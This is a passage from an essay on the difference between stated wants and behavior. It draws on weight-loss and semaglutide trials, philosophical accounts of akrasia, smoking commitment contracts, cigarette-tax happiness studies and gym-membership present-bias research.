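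Only 0.69 kg of that loss was fat, and much of the rest was presumably water, which contains no energy. The fat is harder to explain, because 0.69 kg of it contains about 6,500 kcal. Either the measurements of energy or fat were very inaccurate, or the model leaves out something that matters over periods as short as two weeks. Hall and colleagues did check their model against feeding studies they had not used to build it, so there is more reason to trust it over a year than over two weeks. If the critics are right, an observer has even less reason to judge a dieter by two weeks of weight change.

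### Ten years of help

The Look AHEAD trial is better evidence of what sustained trying can do than the results of ordinary dieters, many of whom try alone and stop early. It randomly assigned 5,145 American adults with type 2 diabetes who were overweight or obese to one of two programs. *Dietary Patterns During Weight Loss Maintenance vs. Weight Regain* (2026) describes the intensive program, which included group sessions, a calorie limit, meal replacements and more exercise, with a target of losing about 7% of body weight in the first year. Monthly meetings followed for another three years. The comparison group had three general information sessions a year.

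After one year, the intensive group had lost 8.6% of their weight and the comparison group 0.7%, according to the *2025 Brazilian evidence-based guideline on the management of obesity*. By the end of the study, after a median of 9.6 years, the losses were 6.0% and 3.5%. *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* reports that at eight years, half of the intensive group had lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 36% of the comparison group. But 26% of the intensive group and 39% of the comparison group weighed more than when they started.

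Because participants were randomly assigned to the programs, the two groups must have wanted to lose weight about equally at the start. Yet the intensive group lost 12 times as much in a year because of the help it received. An observer who measured desire by weight lost would have wrongly concluded that the intensive group's desire was 12 times as strong.

In the later years, the intensive group regained about 30% of the weight they had lost. In Hall's model, people who keep up the same effort don't regain weight like this, so some of the group probably did ease off. That is stronger evidence about how long people can resist a raised appetite, with fewer meetings to help them, than about whether they still wanted to be thinner.

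### What happens when a drug lowers appetite

If low success comes from a weak wish to be thin, a drug that reduces hunger should not help much. If it comes from appetite, such a drug should help a lot. Drug companies have in effect run this test with semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. (Tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone.)

In STEP 1, a trial that Wilding and colleagues published in 2021, 1,961 adults without diabetes received a weekly injection of either semaglutide or a placebo, without knowing which. All of them reported having tried and failed to lose weight by dieting, and all received regular counseling and a plan to eat 500 kcal a day less. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their weight and the placebo group 2.4%, although both groups had the same stated goal.

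A second trial, STEP 4, tested what happens when people stop taking the drug. Rubino and colleagues (2021) gave all the participants semaglutide for 20 weeks, and they lost 10.6% of their weight. A third of the 803 participants were then switched to a placebo without being told. Over the next 48 weeks, those who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9%, while those who were switched gained 6.9%. Switching to a placebo presumably did not make the second group stop wanting to be thin.

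The drugs work by making people eat much less. *Beyond GLP-1 Agonists* summarizes 10 trials with 282 participants, in which two older drugs of the same type had no overall effect on how much energy people used. In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, a six-week trial from 2025, researchers gave 114 adults tirzepatide, a placebo or an older drug, and then served them a lunch at which they could eat as much as they liked. In the third week, people on tirzepatide ate 525 kcal less than people on the placebo. *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* (2026) reviews an earlier trial in 117 people with diabetes, which still found a difference of 310 kcal at lunch after 28 weeks.

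Hall could match his model to the weights of people on semaglutide only by cutting the appetite response from 95 to 49 kcal a day per kilogram lost and raising the downward push on intake to 1,300 kcal a day. Tirzepatide required almost the same cut in the appetite response. For semaglutide, the two changes imply an eventual loss of about 17.6 kg. With the same push and a normal appetite response, the loss would stop at about 10.8 kg.

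Patients often say that the drugs quiet their "food noise", meaning thoughts about food that keep intruding when they are trying to do something else. The 2025 trial measured similar experiences, though it did not report on food noise by name. People on tirzepatide reported less hunger, fewer cravings and less of a reaction to food around them. In brain scans, tirzepatide did not significantly change the response to photographs of highly palatable food as a whole, but it reduced activity in several regions when the food was high in both fat and sugar.

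The newest study is much weaker. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, a pilot from November 2026, followed 38 adults for their first three months on one of the two drugs. They lost 7.2 kg on average and reported fewer cravings and less difficulty resisting hunger between meals. The study had no control group, and its questionnaire had not been validated.

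None of these trials measured how much people wanted to be thin, so we can only infer that this desire stayed the same. The inference is fairly safe, because random assignment made the groups alike at the start, and people who volunteer for a year of weekly injections are already trying to lose weight. The participants in STEP 1 who lost 15% of their weight had failed at earlier diets, but many of them had wanted to be thinner all along, despite those failures.

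### Did the drug change a preference or a volition?

A defender of revealed preference can reasonably reply that the drug changed what these people preferred, because they now want food less. On this view, they preferred a large lunch to a smaller waist before the injections, and their behavior accurately reflected that preference. Nothing was wrong with their volition, and the drug didn't change it.

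The 2025 trial gives this reply some support. Tirzepatide reduced hunger and craving but did not change "volitional restriction", which is how far people say they deliberately limit what they eat. This is broader than a volition, but it is close to what most people mean by willpower. Participants ate 525 kcal less at lunch without reporting any more restraint, and nobody had asked them to hold back.

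Even if we accept the reply, failing to lose weight doesn't show that the wish to be thin was weak. As with the person who would rather keep their usual dinners, choosing lunch shows only that hunger was stronger than that wish. When the drug reduced the hunger, the wish turned out to have been strong enough to matter.

The reply also assumes that hunger works only by changing how people rank their options. Hunger could instead keep people from carrying out their decisions, so that someone who decides on a small lunch eats a large one without choosing to. A trial could test these possibilities by asking people to order the next day's lunch just after a meal, when they are full, and then letting them change the order when they sit down to eat. If the drug leads people to order less in advance, it has changed what they want to eat. If they order the same amount in advance but stick to the order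 more often, the drug is acting at mealtime, either on what they want then or on their ability to carry out a plan.

Telling those last two apart would require another test. A drug that strengthened people's general ability to carry out their plans should also help with plans unrelated to food, like keeping a hand in ice water for two minutes or getting up when the alarm rings. If it helps only at meals, the defender of revealed preference is probably right about what changed. The questionnaire results already support that view somewhat, but they cover six weeks and rely on people's own descriptions of their restraint.

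## Quitting smoking: acting against one's own stated wish

A dieter's weight depends partly on metabolism, which nobody can change by deciding to. Smoking looks simpler, because taking out a cigarette, lighting it and putting it to one's lips are all ordinary voluntary movements. If someone says "I want to quit" and lights up anyway, we can't explain this by how their body responded to their actions.

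Many people smoke despite wanting to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, reports that 67.7% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, 53.3% had tried in the past year and 8.8% had succeeded. The 67.7% figure is still the latest official one, but the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion has newer, age-adjusted figures for attempts and successes, in separate tables. Between 2022 and 2024, attempts hardly changed, going from 55.3% to 54.9%, while successes rose from 9.6% to 11.4%.

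A person counts as having succeeded only if they stopped between six months and a year before the survey. Someone who stopped four months before it and never smokes again therefore counts as having tried but not succeeded. People who fail one year may also quit later. By 2021, 66.5% of adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to the CDC.

The wish to quit is also a poor predictor of who tries. Among smokers aged 45 to 64, 69.9% wanted to quit but only 47.5% had tried in the past year. Among those aged 18 to 24, more had tried (74.4%) than wanted to quit (56.5%, plus or minus 13 points). Some of these younger smokers may have tried, failed and stopped wanting to quit.

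### Smoking as the preferred plan

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), argued that smokers are not necessarily making a mistake. As Gruber and Mullainathan summarize the model in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2002), each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, which lowers the smoker's well-being but makes the next cigarette worth more to them. On this account, smokers know this, weigh the pleasure now against the harm later, and follow the plan that comes out best, so those who keep smoking prefer to do so.

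Some invented numbers show how such a person could still regret it. Suppose that for someone who isn't addicted, a year without smoking is worth 10 and a year of smoking is worth 11. For an addict, a year of smoking is worth 9. A year of abstaining is worth only 4 because of the cravings, but it ends the addiction. The person values each year at 70% of the year before it. Adding up all future years gives these totals:

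| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Never start | 33.3 |
| Start, then keep smoking | 32.0 |
| Already addicted, keep smoking | 30.0 |
| Already addicted, quit now | 27.3 |

This person would never have started smoking if they had understood the consequences. But if they started at 15 without understanding them, their best plan now is to continue. They can truthfully say they wish they didn't smoke and would love to quit if quitting were painless. They are like the person who wants to be thin but doesn't want to give up their usual dinners. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but think they would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them.

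The model explains failed attempts less easily. A rational addict might quit after a health scare or a price rise, and a first attempt might be a reasonable way to find out how bad the cravings are. But the model does not easily explain why someone with a settled plan to smoke would quit every January and start again every February.

In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan defends the view that addicts do what they prefer. Under his "Gun-to-the-Head Test", if a threat would make a person stop, they were able to stop all along, and their behavior reflects a preference. No threat can stop the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease, but most smokers would put out a cigarette at gunpoint, and many go without smoking on a ten-hour flight, where the penalty is much milder.

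Caplan's test shows that smoking, unlike a tremor, can be stopped under threat. But suppose the gunman guarded a smoker and a keen jogger for a year, so that both stopped. Afterward the jogger would go straight back to running and resent the lost year, while the smoker might well thank the gunman. The test can't distinguish between them because it measures only their ability to stop, and they differ in what they want.

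### Judging one thing best and doing another

In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson considered a person who smokes intentionally, believes they could refrain, and judges that, all things considered, refraining would be better. This is called akrasia, and it need not involve temptation. In one of Davidson's examples, a man is comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that on balance he would do better to stay in bed, but gets up anyway.

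Such cases seem common, but Davidson noticed that two plausible principles appear to rule them out. He set out three premises:

1. If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes they are free to do either, they will do x if they do either one intentionally.
2. If a person judges that doing x would be better than doing y, they want to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their own judgment of what is best.

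If a smoker judges that refraining would be better than smoking, the second premise implies that they want to refrain more than they want to smoke. The first premise then implies that they will refrain, so the third looks false. One solution is to reject the second premise and say that people can judge one thing better while wanting another more, but Davidson wanted to keep all three premises.

Davidson distinguished two kinds of judgment. A conditional judgment is relative to some reasons. Given the risk of cancer, refraining is better, but given how tense I am, smoking is better. A person can accept both, just as they can accept that a falling barometer is evidence for rain and a red sunset is evidence against it. A judgment about what is best "all things considered" is still conditional, because it is relative to all the person's reasons. An all-out judgment, as Davidson later called it,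 is unconditional, such as the judgment that smoking is better. This kind leads to action.

The first two premises concern all-out judgments, and the third concerns conditional ones. The akratic smoker makes the conditional judgment that all their reasons together favor refraining, but judges all-out that smoking is better and lights the cigarette. They haven't contradicted themselves, but they are irrational because they have violated what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best given all the available reasons.

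On this account, the smoker prefers the cigarette when they light it, which is an all-out judgment. "I want to quit" expresses their conditional judgment about what their reasons support. Someone who sees them smoke learns only about the all-out judgment.

In *Practical Reasoning and Weakness of the Will* (1979), Michael Bratman objects that people can be weaker-willed than Davidson allows. He imagines a drinker, Sam, who says that abstaining would be best but keeps drinking. Many smokers would say the same about quitting. Davidson has to reply that Sam means only that his reasons favor abstaining, and Sam could fairly object that he knows what he means. It is probably simpler to give up the second premise.

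### Wanting a different desire to win

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes the conflict as one between levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want to take it.

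A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Despite its name, this is a preference about oneself and doesn't initiate any movement.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to prevail, but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to revive it if it faded. Both might take the same dose at the same hour every day, so a record of what they took would not distinguish them. But if both were offered the imaginary brain implant that ends a smoking habit, the unwilling addict would accept it and the willing one would refuse.

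Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can't resist, whereas Davidson's akratic believes they can resist. Smokers who get through a ten-hour flight without smoking can resist for at least that long, so in this respect they are more like Davidson's akratic. But they can still have the second-order volition Frankfurt describes, which is a preference that their desire to refrain be the one they act on.

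Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. A gay man brought up to think homosexuality is wrong may desperately want not to be attracted to men. Most of us would not say that this wish, rather than the attraction, is what he really wants. A smoker's wish to be rid of a craving might likewise come from other people's disapproval. Frankfurt's levels help describe the smoker's conflict, but an observer can't assume that the higher-level desire is always what the smoker really wants.

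### "Wanting" without liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think part of the conflict arises separately from the smoker's evaluations. In their theory, first published in 1993, brain circuits that use dopamine produce a pull toward rewards and the sights and smells associated with them. They call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, or incentive salience. It differs from liking, which is the pleasure of the reward, and from ordinary wanting, which depends on what a person thinks would be good. In some people, repeated drug use makes these circuits more reactive for a long time, so the pull grows even though the drug is no more enjoyable than before.

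Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested part of this theory on rats in 2000. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, learned that a certain cue meant free sugar was coming. The researchers then injected either amphetamine, which raises dopamine, or a harmless solution into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system. During the test, the lever produced nothing. Rats on amphetamine pressed it much more than the others while the cue was on, but not much more when it was off.

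If amphetamine had simply made the rats value sugar more, they should have pressed harder throughout. They didn't seem to enjoy it more, either. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste, as human babies do, and amphetamine did not increase this reaction.

Rats can't say whether they wish they pressed less, so the experiment separates "wanting" from liking but not from considered desire. It also used sugar and amphetamine, and nicotine may be different. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge review the later evidence and compare their theory with others that emphasize withdrawal, habit or poor impulse control. They argue that their theory still helps explain why cues can trigger cravings and relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

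If this account is right, a smoker can still prefer not to smoke even while smoking. The smell of smoke in a bar produces an urge, but the urge isn't a preference because it doesn't rank one imagined state of the world above another. It acts later, between the intention to abstain and the volition to lift the cigarette.

### Betting against one's future self

A rational addict has no reason to sign a contract that fines them for smoking. If they plan to quit, they can do so without the contract, and if they don't, they will only lose money. People who now wish to quit but expect to smoke anyway might sign one.

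Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers such a contract. Staff of a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao approached 2,000 smokers in the street and randomly chose 781 to receive the offer. Those who signed put at least 50 pesos (about a dollar) into an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. A collector offered most of them weekly visits to pick up further deposits. After six months, the average signer had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Signers then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

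At 12 months, long after the money had been returned or lost, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find. People who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. The range depends on assumptions about the people who did not take the test, who were more than a third of the total. Only 9% to 15% of the control group passed, so the offer raised the quit rate by more than a third. A different group received cards with graphic pictures, such as diseased lungs, which had no detectable effect.

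Only 83 of the 781 people signed, and 54 of those failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. At 12 months, 21 signers passed. That is 2.7% of everyone who received the offer, so the signers alone can't account for a gain of 3.4 percentage points, even if none of them would have quit otherwise. The rest of the gain must be due to chance, or the offer must have encouraged some people who turned it down to quit.

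Becker and Murphy's theory has trouble explaining why people signed. But the trial doesn't help us choose among the other accounts, since Davidson's akratic, Frankfurt's unwilling addict and a person who fears that the smell of a bar will trigger a craving would all have reason to sign. The trial also combined the fine with weekly visits from a collector, whom the signers may not have wanted to disappoint. One man who quit had originally signed up for a different reason, to save for his wife's cancer medicine.

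Another signer worked in a go-go bar, where customers and colleagues kept offering her free cigarettes. She resisted them while her savings were at stake, but relapsed soon after the one-year mark and went back to about 20 a day. Her cravings were evidently not irresistible, since the prospect of losing a modest sum had been enough to keep her from smoking. But Robinson and Berridge would expect her to relapse once the fine was gone, because the cues were still there.

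### What a refusal shows

Some of the 89% who refused the offer may still have wanted to quit. Before the offer, about 72% of the group had said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 18% wanted to stop now. Even in that 18%, only about one in six signed.

Refusing the contract is weak evidence of insincerity, though. Some smokers may have distrusted a stranger asking for money in the street, or expected to fail and lose it. Others may have been naive, expecting to quit without help. Gruber and Mullainathan cite American figures on how wrong such expectations can be. Of high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue.

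The Philippine trial also provides a rough check on whether the people who refused the contract cared less about quitting. If they did, they should have quit less often than the control group, which included every kind of smoker. In the largest wave of the trial, 10.7% of those who refused passed the 12-month test, compared with 8.5% of the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that smokers may differ less in how much they want to quit than in how much they expect a contract to help.

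### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

Smokers can't opt out of a cigarette tax. If they are rational addicts, the tax must leave them worse off, because anyone who would gain by smoking less could already have done so. But smokers who give too much weight to the present, and know it, may welcome a tax that will make them smoke less later. Both kinds of smoker buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises, so researchers can't use sales figures to tell them apart.

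Gruber and Mullainathan therefore looked at happiness, combining surveys of 36,421 Americans and 100,663 Canadians with the cigarette tax in each person's state or province at the time. They used age, income, education and similar facts to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, then tested whether likely smokers became happier relative to others when taxes rose. They did not simply compare smokers before and after a tax increase because the tax itself changes who smokes.

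In the United States, each extra 10 cents of cigarette tax lowered the share of likely smokers who were "not too happy" by about 1.6 percentage points, relative to people unlikely to smoke. In Canada the drop was about half a point. Taxes on beer, gasoline and general sales had no similar effect, so extra public spending probably doesn't explain the drop.

The American effect is suspiciously large. It implies that a 50-cent tax would raise a smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. It is also hard to reconcile with the Philippine trial, in which only one in nine smokers signed the contract. Naive smokers should resent a tax because they see no need for it, so an average gain in happiness requires many smokers who know their own weakness.

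Happiness can also rise when a person gets something they didn't prefer. Suppose a tax makes each year of smoking worth 7.5 instead of 9 to the addict in the earlier example. Continuing to smoke is now worth 25 in total and quitting is worth 27.3, so they quit. They are worse off than before the tax, when continuing was worth 30. But after one miserable year, each year is worth 10, compared with 9 before the tax, and they will tell a survey that they are happier. Gruber and Mullainathan saw this problem and checked whether happiness rose soon after a tax change in Canada. It did, but the surveys were a year or more apart, long enough for the worst of quitting to be over. The abstract of the journal version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, concludes only that the effects of these taxes are more complex than simple rational models predict.

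Later studies disagree. *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) used surveys of 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions. Higher prices lowered life satisfaction among likely smokers, including those who wanted to quit, while bans on smoking in workplaces, bars and restaurants raised it among smokers who wanted to quit. This is roughly what Robinson and Berridge's theory would suggest, because a ban removes the sight and smell of other people's cigarettes, while a tax leaves them in place and makes giving in more expensive.

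In Britain the pattern was the reverse. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, followed individuals over almost 20 years. According to Frontier Economics' summary, *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can improve smokers’ well-being*, higher taxes modestly improved the well-being of likely smokers compared with other people, but smoking bans did not. Odermatt and Stutzer note that in an earlier version of the study, taxes seemed to make non-smokers less happy, so likely smokers may have gained only by comparison. They also cite an American study by Abel Brodeur, which found no difference in how taxes affected smokers and non-smokers, but found that bans improved the well-being of smokers who did not quit.

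Because their results are so mixed, the happiness studies can't show that smokers in general prefer to be taxed. Researchers could measure this preference more directly by asking smokers, before a tax or ban takes effect, whether they would vote for it. They would need to ask some smokers just after a cigarette and others after several hours without one.

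## Paying for a gym and not going: planning now, choosing later

A smoker might favor a cigarette tax just after smoking and oppose it a few hours later. A third person in the 2011 online argument about dieting thought this kind of time inconsistency explains most of the confusion over "want". On this view, people always know what they want at the moment. They want to eat the donut but also want not to have eaten it, just as they don't want to exercise but would like to have exercised.

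Gyms are a good place to test this idea, because members pay in advance for something they must choose again on every visit.

### Seventeen dollars a visit

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) compared the contracts signed by 7,752 members of three American health clubs with their daily attendance over three years. Two of the clubs offered new members the same three options. A monthly contract cost $70 to $85 a month and renewed automatically until the member canceled, in person or by letter. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year unless the member signed up again. A ten-visit pass cost $100.

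Employers paid part of the fee for many members, so the researchers concentrated on 866 people who paid $70 or more a month themselves. In their first six months, these people went 4.36 times a month on average and paid $17.27 a visit, when a pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they paid.

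A monthly contract at $80 makes sense for anyone who goes more than eight times a month, and people seem to expect to go that often. The researchers interviewed 48 gym users in a California shopping mall, who predicted an average of 9.5 visits for the next month. Members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. When the researchers asked the same 48 people to suppose they would go only five times a month, 30 preferred the pass.

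The people in the mall were not the people in the club records, which weakens the comparison. But *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) later found a similar gap within a single gym in the American Midwest. Its members predicted 11.5 visits over the next four weeks, and those who received no reward for going made 7.2.

Members were also slow to leave. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that monthly members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. One in five took at least four months. Annual members didn't have to cancel, because their contracts ran out. As a result, monthly members were 17% more likely than similar annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, although they had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time.

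A monthly gym contract is evidence of what people preferred and expected on the day they signed it. An economist who saw only the contracts would wrongly conclude that monthly members went to the gym at least twice a week.

### A ranking that flips

Economists usually explain this pattern by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. The standard version, the beta-delta model, goes back to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, and David Laibson applied it to self-control in the 1990s. At time t, a person values a course of action as

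U = u(t) + β × [δ × u(t+1) + δ² × u(t+2) + …]

Here u(t) is the benefit minus the cost at time t. The constant δ measures ordinary patience and gives u(t) slightly less weight with each further day of delay. The constant β, which is at most 1, shrinks all future values by the same proportion.

Suppose a gym visit requires effort valued at 6 on the day and brings health benefits valued at 8 later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. When someone plans next Tuesday's visit, both the effort and the benefits are in the future, so the visit is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and they intend to go. On Tuesday, the effort is immediate and only the benefits are discounted, so the visit is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 and they stay home. They have learned nothing new about the gym or their health, and on Wednesday they will plan to go the following Tuesday.

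Ordinary impatience can't produce this reversal. With β = 1 and δ = 0.7 a day, and the benefit arriving a day after the visit, going is worth −0.4 on the day. A day in advance it is worth 0.7 × (−6) + 0.49 × 8 = −0.28, which is also negative, so this person never planned to go. They are time-consistent, meaning they rank the options the same way at both times.

Nothing in the beta-delta account breaks down between intention and movement. On Monday the person prefers going, and on Tuesday they prefer staying home and do exactly that. The model needs two rankings and no separate faculty of will, so the person in the 2011 argument was right that time alone can explain a failure of this kind. (It can't explain the paralyzed man's still hand.)

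The model assumes that Monday's intention does not by itself affect what a person chooses on Tuesday. This leaves no obvious role for planning prompts, which are meant to help people follow through on an intention without changing what they want.

### Who signs which contract

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call people sophisticated if they know on Monday that they will stay home on Tuesday. Naive people have the same present bias but expect to be free of it from tomorrow on. Many people are probably in between and foresee only part of the change.

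These beliefs affect which contracts people choose. Suppose that in one month a visit takes effort worth 6 on four days and effort worth 3 on four others, and that every visit brings a benefit worth 8. The gym sells a membership for 6, billed at the end of the month, or single visits for 1 each, paid at the door.

| Person | Visits expected | Contract chosen | Visits made | Price per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
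| Time-consistent (β = 1) | 8 | Membership | 8 | 0.75 |
| Naive (β = 0.7) | 8 | Membership | 4 | 1.50 |
| Sophisticated (β = 0.7) | 4 | Single visits | 4 | 1.00 |

The naive person buys the membership for the same reason as the time-consistent one, but then goes only on days when going is easy. Anyone designing software to infer preferences from behavior has to allow for both kinds of buyer, since their contracts look identical.

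Sophisticated people may also pay more per visit than the charge at the door, but they do so on purpose. Suppose the harder visits take an effort of 5 instead of 6, and the membership costs 10. Without a membership, the effort and the door charge of 1 add up to 6. A person with β = 0.7 values the benefit at only 5.6 on the day, so they would skip the harder visits. With a membership, only the effort counts on the day, so they go all eight times. They pay 1.25 a visit, but viewed from the start of the month, their net benefit is 22 with the membership and 16 without it (before multiplying both by 0.7).

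So the $17 visits don't prove that gym members are naive, but the slow cancellations are better evidence. Suppose canceling is $15 worth of trouble and saves $1 a day. With β = 0.7, waiting until tomorrow makes the trouble feel $4.50 smaller and costs at most a dollar. A naive member puts it off, expecting to cancel tomorrow, then does the same the next day. A sophisticated member knows they will also want to wait tomorrow, and will accept a delay of only about six days before the lost savings outweigh the benefit of putting it off.

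DellaVigna and Malmendier also modeled the more realistic case where the trouble of cancelling varies from day to day. In this model, sophisticated members took less than 15 days on average to cancel, even with a β of 0.5. Naive members with a β of 0.7 took more than 60 days, as real members did. The model matches real members only if the trouble doesn't vary too much, because a naive member will cancel on a day when cancelling happens to be easy.

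Other explanations account for parts of the evidence. Members may have forgotten to cancel, but that doesn't explain why people overestimate their visits. Sales staff may have pushed the monthly contract, but a health insurer had told 1,566 of the members that they could pay $6 a visit, and they still took monthly contracts that worked out at $10.31 a visit.

The researchers could not rule out that people overestimate their future efficiency. Someone may expect next month to be less hectic than this one, and be wrong every month. Their preference for staying home on hectic days hasn't changed, but they have underestimated how many such days there will be. The club records can't separate this mistake from naive present bias.

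### When resisting has a cost

The beta-delta model doesn't include the struggle to make oneself act. In the model, a person goes to the gym on Tuesday because they prefer going to not going at that moment, and the only effort is the exercise itself. Many people would say that this leaves out the hardest part, which is getting off the sofa.

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person into a farsighted planner and a series of doers who care only about the present. On Tuesday, the planner still wants to go to the gym while the doer wants to stay on the sofa, so the two rankings exist at the same time. The planner can limit the doer's options, as people do when they lock savings into a pension. The planner can also make the doer feel guilty, but guilt reduces the doer's enjoyment.

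Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), managed without the two selves. In their theory, a person has a single, stable ranking, but it covers sets of options as well as the options themselves. A set A is worth

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both x and y range over everything in A. An option's u is how good it is on reflection, and its v is how tempting it is. Suppose going to the gym has a u of 2 and a v of 0, while staying on the sofa has a u of 0 and a v of 1. Going scores 2 against 1, so the person goes. But the evening is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to them, because resisting the sofa cost 1. If the sofa's v rose to 3, they would stay home, and the evening would be worth nothing.

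The theories differ on people who would go to the gym anyway. A beta-delta person who is sure of going on Tuesday has no reason to pay for a contract that forces them to go. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a person might pay up to 1 to have the sofa taken away, even though they weren't going to sit on it. It would therefore be hard to explain with present bias alone why someone who never misses a session still wants to be forced to attend.

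In all these theories, skipping the gym was the better option at the time, whether for a doer, a Tuesday self or a person tired of resisting. In Davidson's account of akrasia, by contrast, the smoker lights up while still judging that, all things considered, it would be better not to.

### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

A commitment contract, such as the deposit contract for Filipino smokers, carries a penalty for failure and no profit for success. A sophisticated person still has a reason to sign one, so economists have often treated signing as a sign of self-knowledge.

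Carrera and colleagues tested this reading on 1,248 gym members by asking them to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the obvious reason to take it is to put pressure on oneself to go. Even so, 49% chose it. With a target of 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, and with a target of 16, 32% did.

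The researchers then reversed the contract, offering a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only for staying *below* the target. Depending on the target, between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of those who had accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less at the same target. Although some people may want help to exercise more and a few may want help to exercise less, nobody can use both at once.

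Inattention doesn't explain the overlap. Excluding people who failed the attention and comprehension checks lowered demand for the "less" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Nor did people misread one contract as the other, since those who expected to make many gym visits thought they were likely to meet the "more" contract and unlikely to meet the "less" one.

Carrera and colleagues suggest that people find such offers hard to value, and that some like to say yes. Errors can make a small demand look much larger. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will sign. Small changes in presentation also affect how many people accept. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 36.2% of students took up a commitment device when they had to opt in, and 52.9% did when they had to opt out to avoid it.

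The researchers also gave a random half of the gym members information about their own past attendance. In the later rounds, they added a warning that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This stronger version made people's forecasts more realistic, and fewer of them signed the contract to exercise more. If signing reflected self-knowledge, more people should have signed. They probably saw that they might miss the target and lose the $80, as 35% of those who took the contract did.

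The contracts did get people to the gym. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it added 3.5 visits for members who had wanted it and 4.0 for members who had not, so wanting the contract was evidently a poor predictor of who would respond to it.

Gym members do have some awareness of their own present bias. Carrera and colleagues also asked how much people would pay to receive a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar a visit at about $8. If they would pay $10, the other $2 is presumably for the reward's effect on their own behavior. On average, members valued each additional future visit at $1.78. Errors in these answers can go in either direction, so they tend to cancel out, unlike errors in a yes-or-no choice.

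From these answers, the forecasts and the actual visits, the researchers estimated an average β of 0.55. Members expected their later selves to act as if β were 0.84, so they foresaw about a third of their bias. Members' willingness to pay for a change in their own behavior is also some evidence against the idea that they only misjudge how busy they will be, because people who made only that mistake would have no reason to pay.

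The $80 was the researchers' money, and people may be more careful with their own. *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) offered members of a Stockholm gym contracts that put their own money at stake, and the offer increased visits. But people can also choose badly with their own money. In the field experiment *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own savings plans and penalties, and 55% defaulted and lost money.

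Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the 12-visit contract ended up about $19 worse off on average. They value each visit by how people rank going and staying home in advance, a common but disputed practice in economics. People do prefer going on every day before the visit, but this method overrides their preference at the time they have to do the exercise.

Choosing between the two selves also assumes that each knows what it wants. But many of these gym members signed up in a single sitting both to go more and to go less, although the person in the 2011 argument thought that people are never confused in the moment about what they want.

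## If-then plans: changing what people do without changing what they want

In the beta-delta model, Monday's intention to go to the gym has no effect of its own on Tuesday's choice. But if preference and volition are distinct, we should be able to change one while holding the other fixed. Some psychologists have tried this by strengthening people's intentions and measuring how much their behavior changed, while others left the intentions alone and helped people act on them.

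### How much behavior follows an intention

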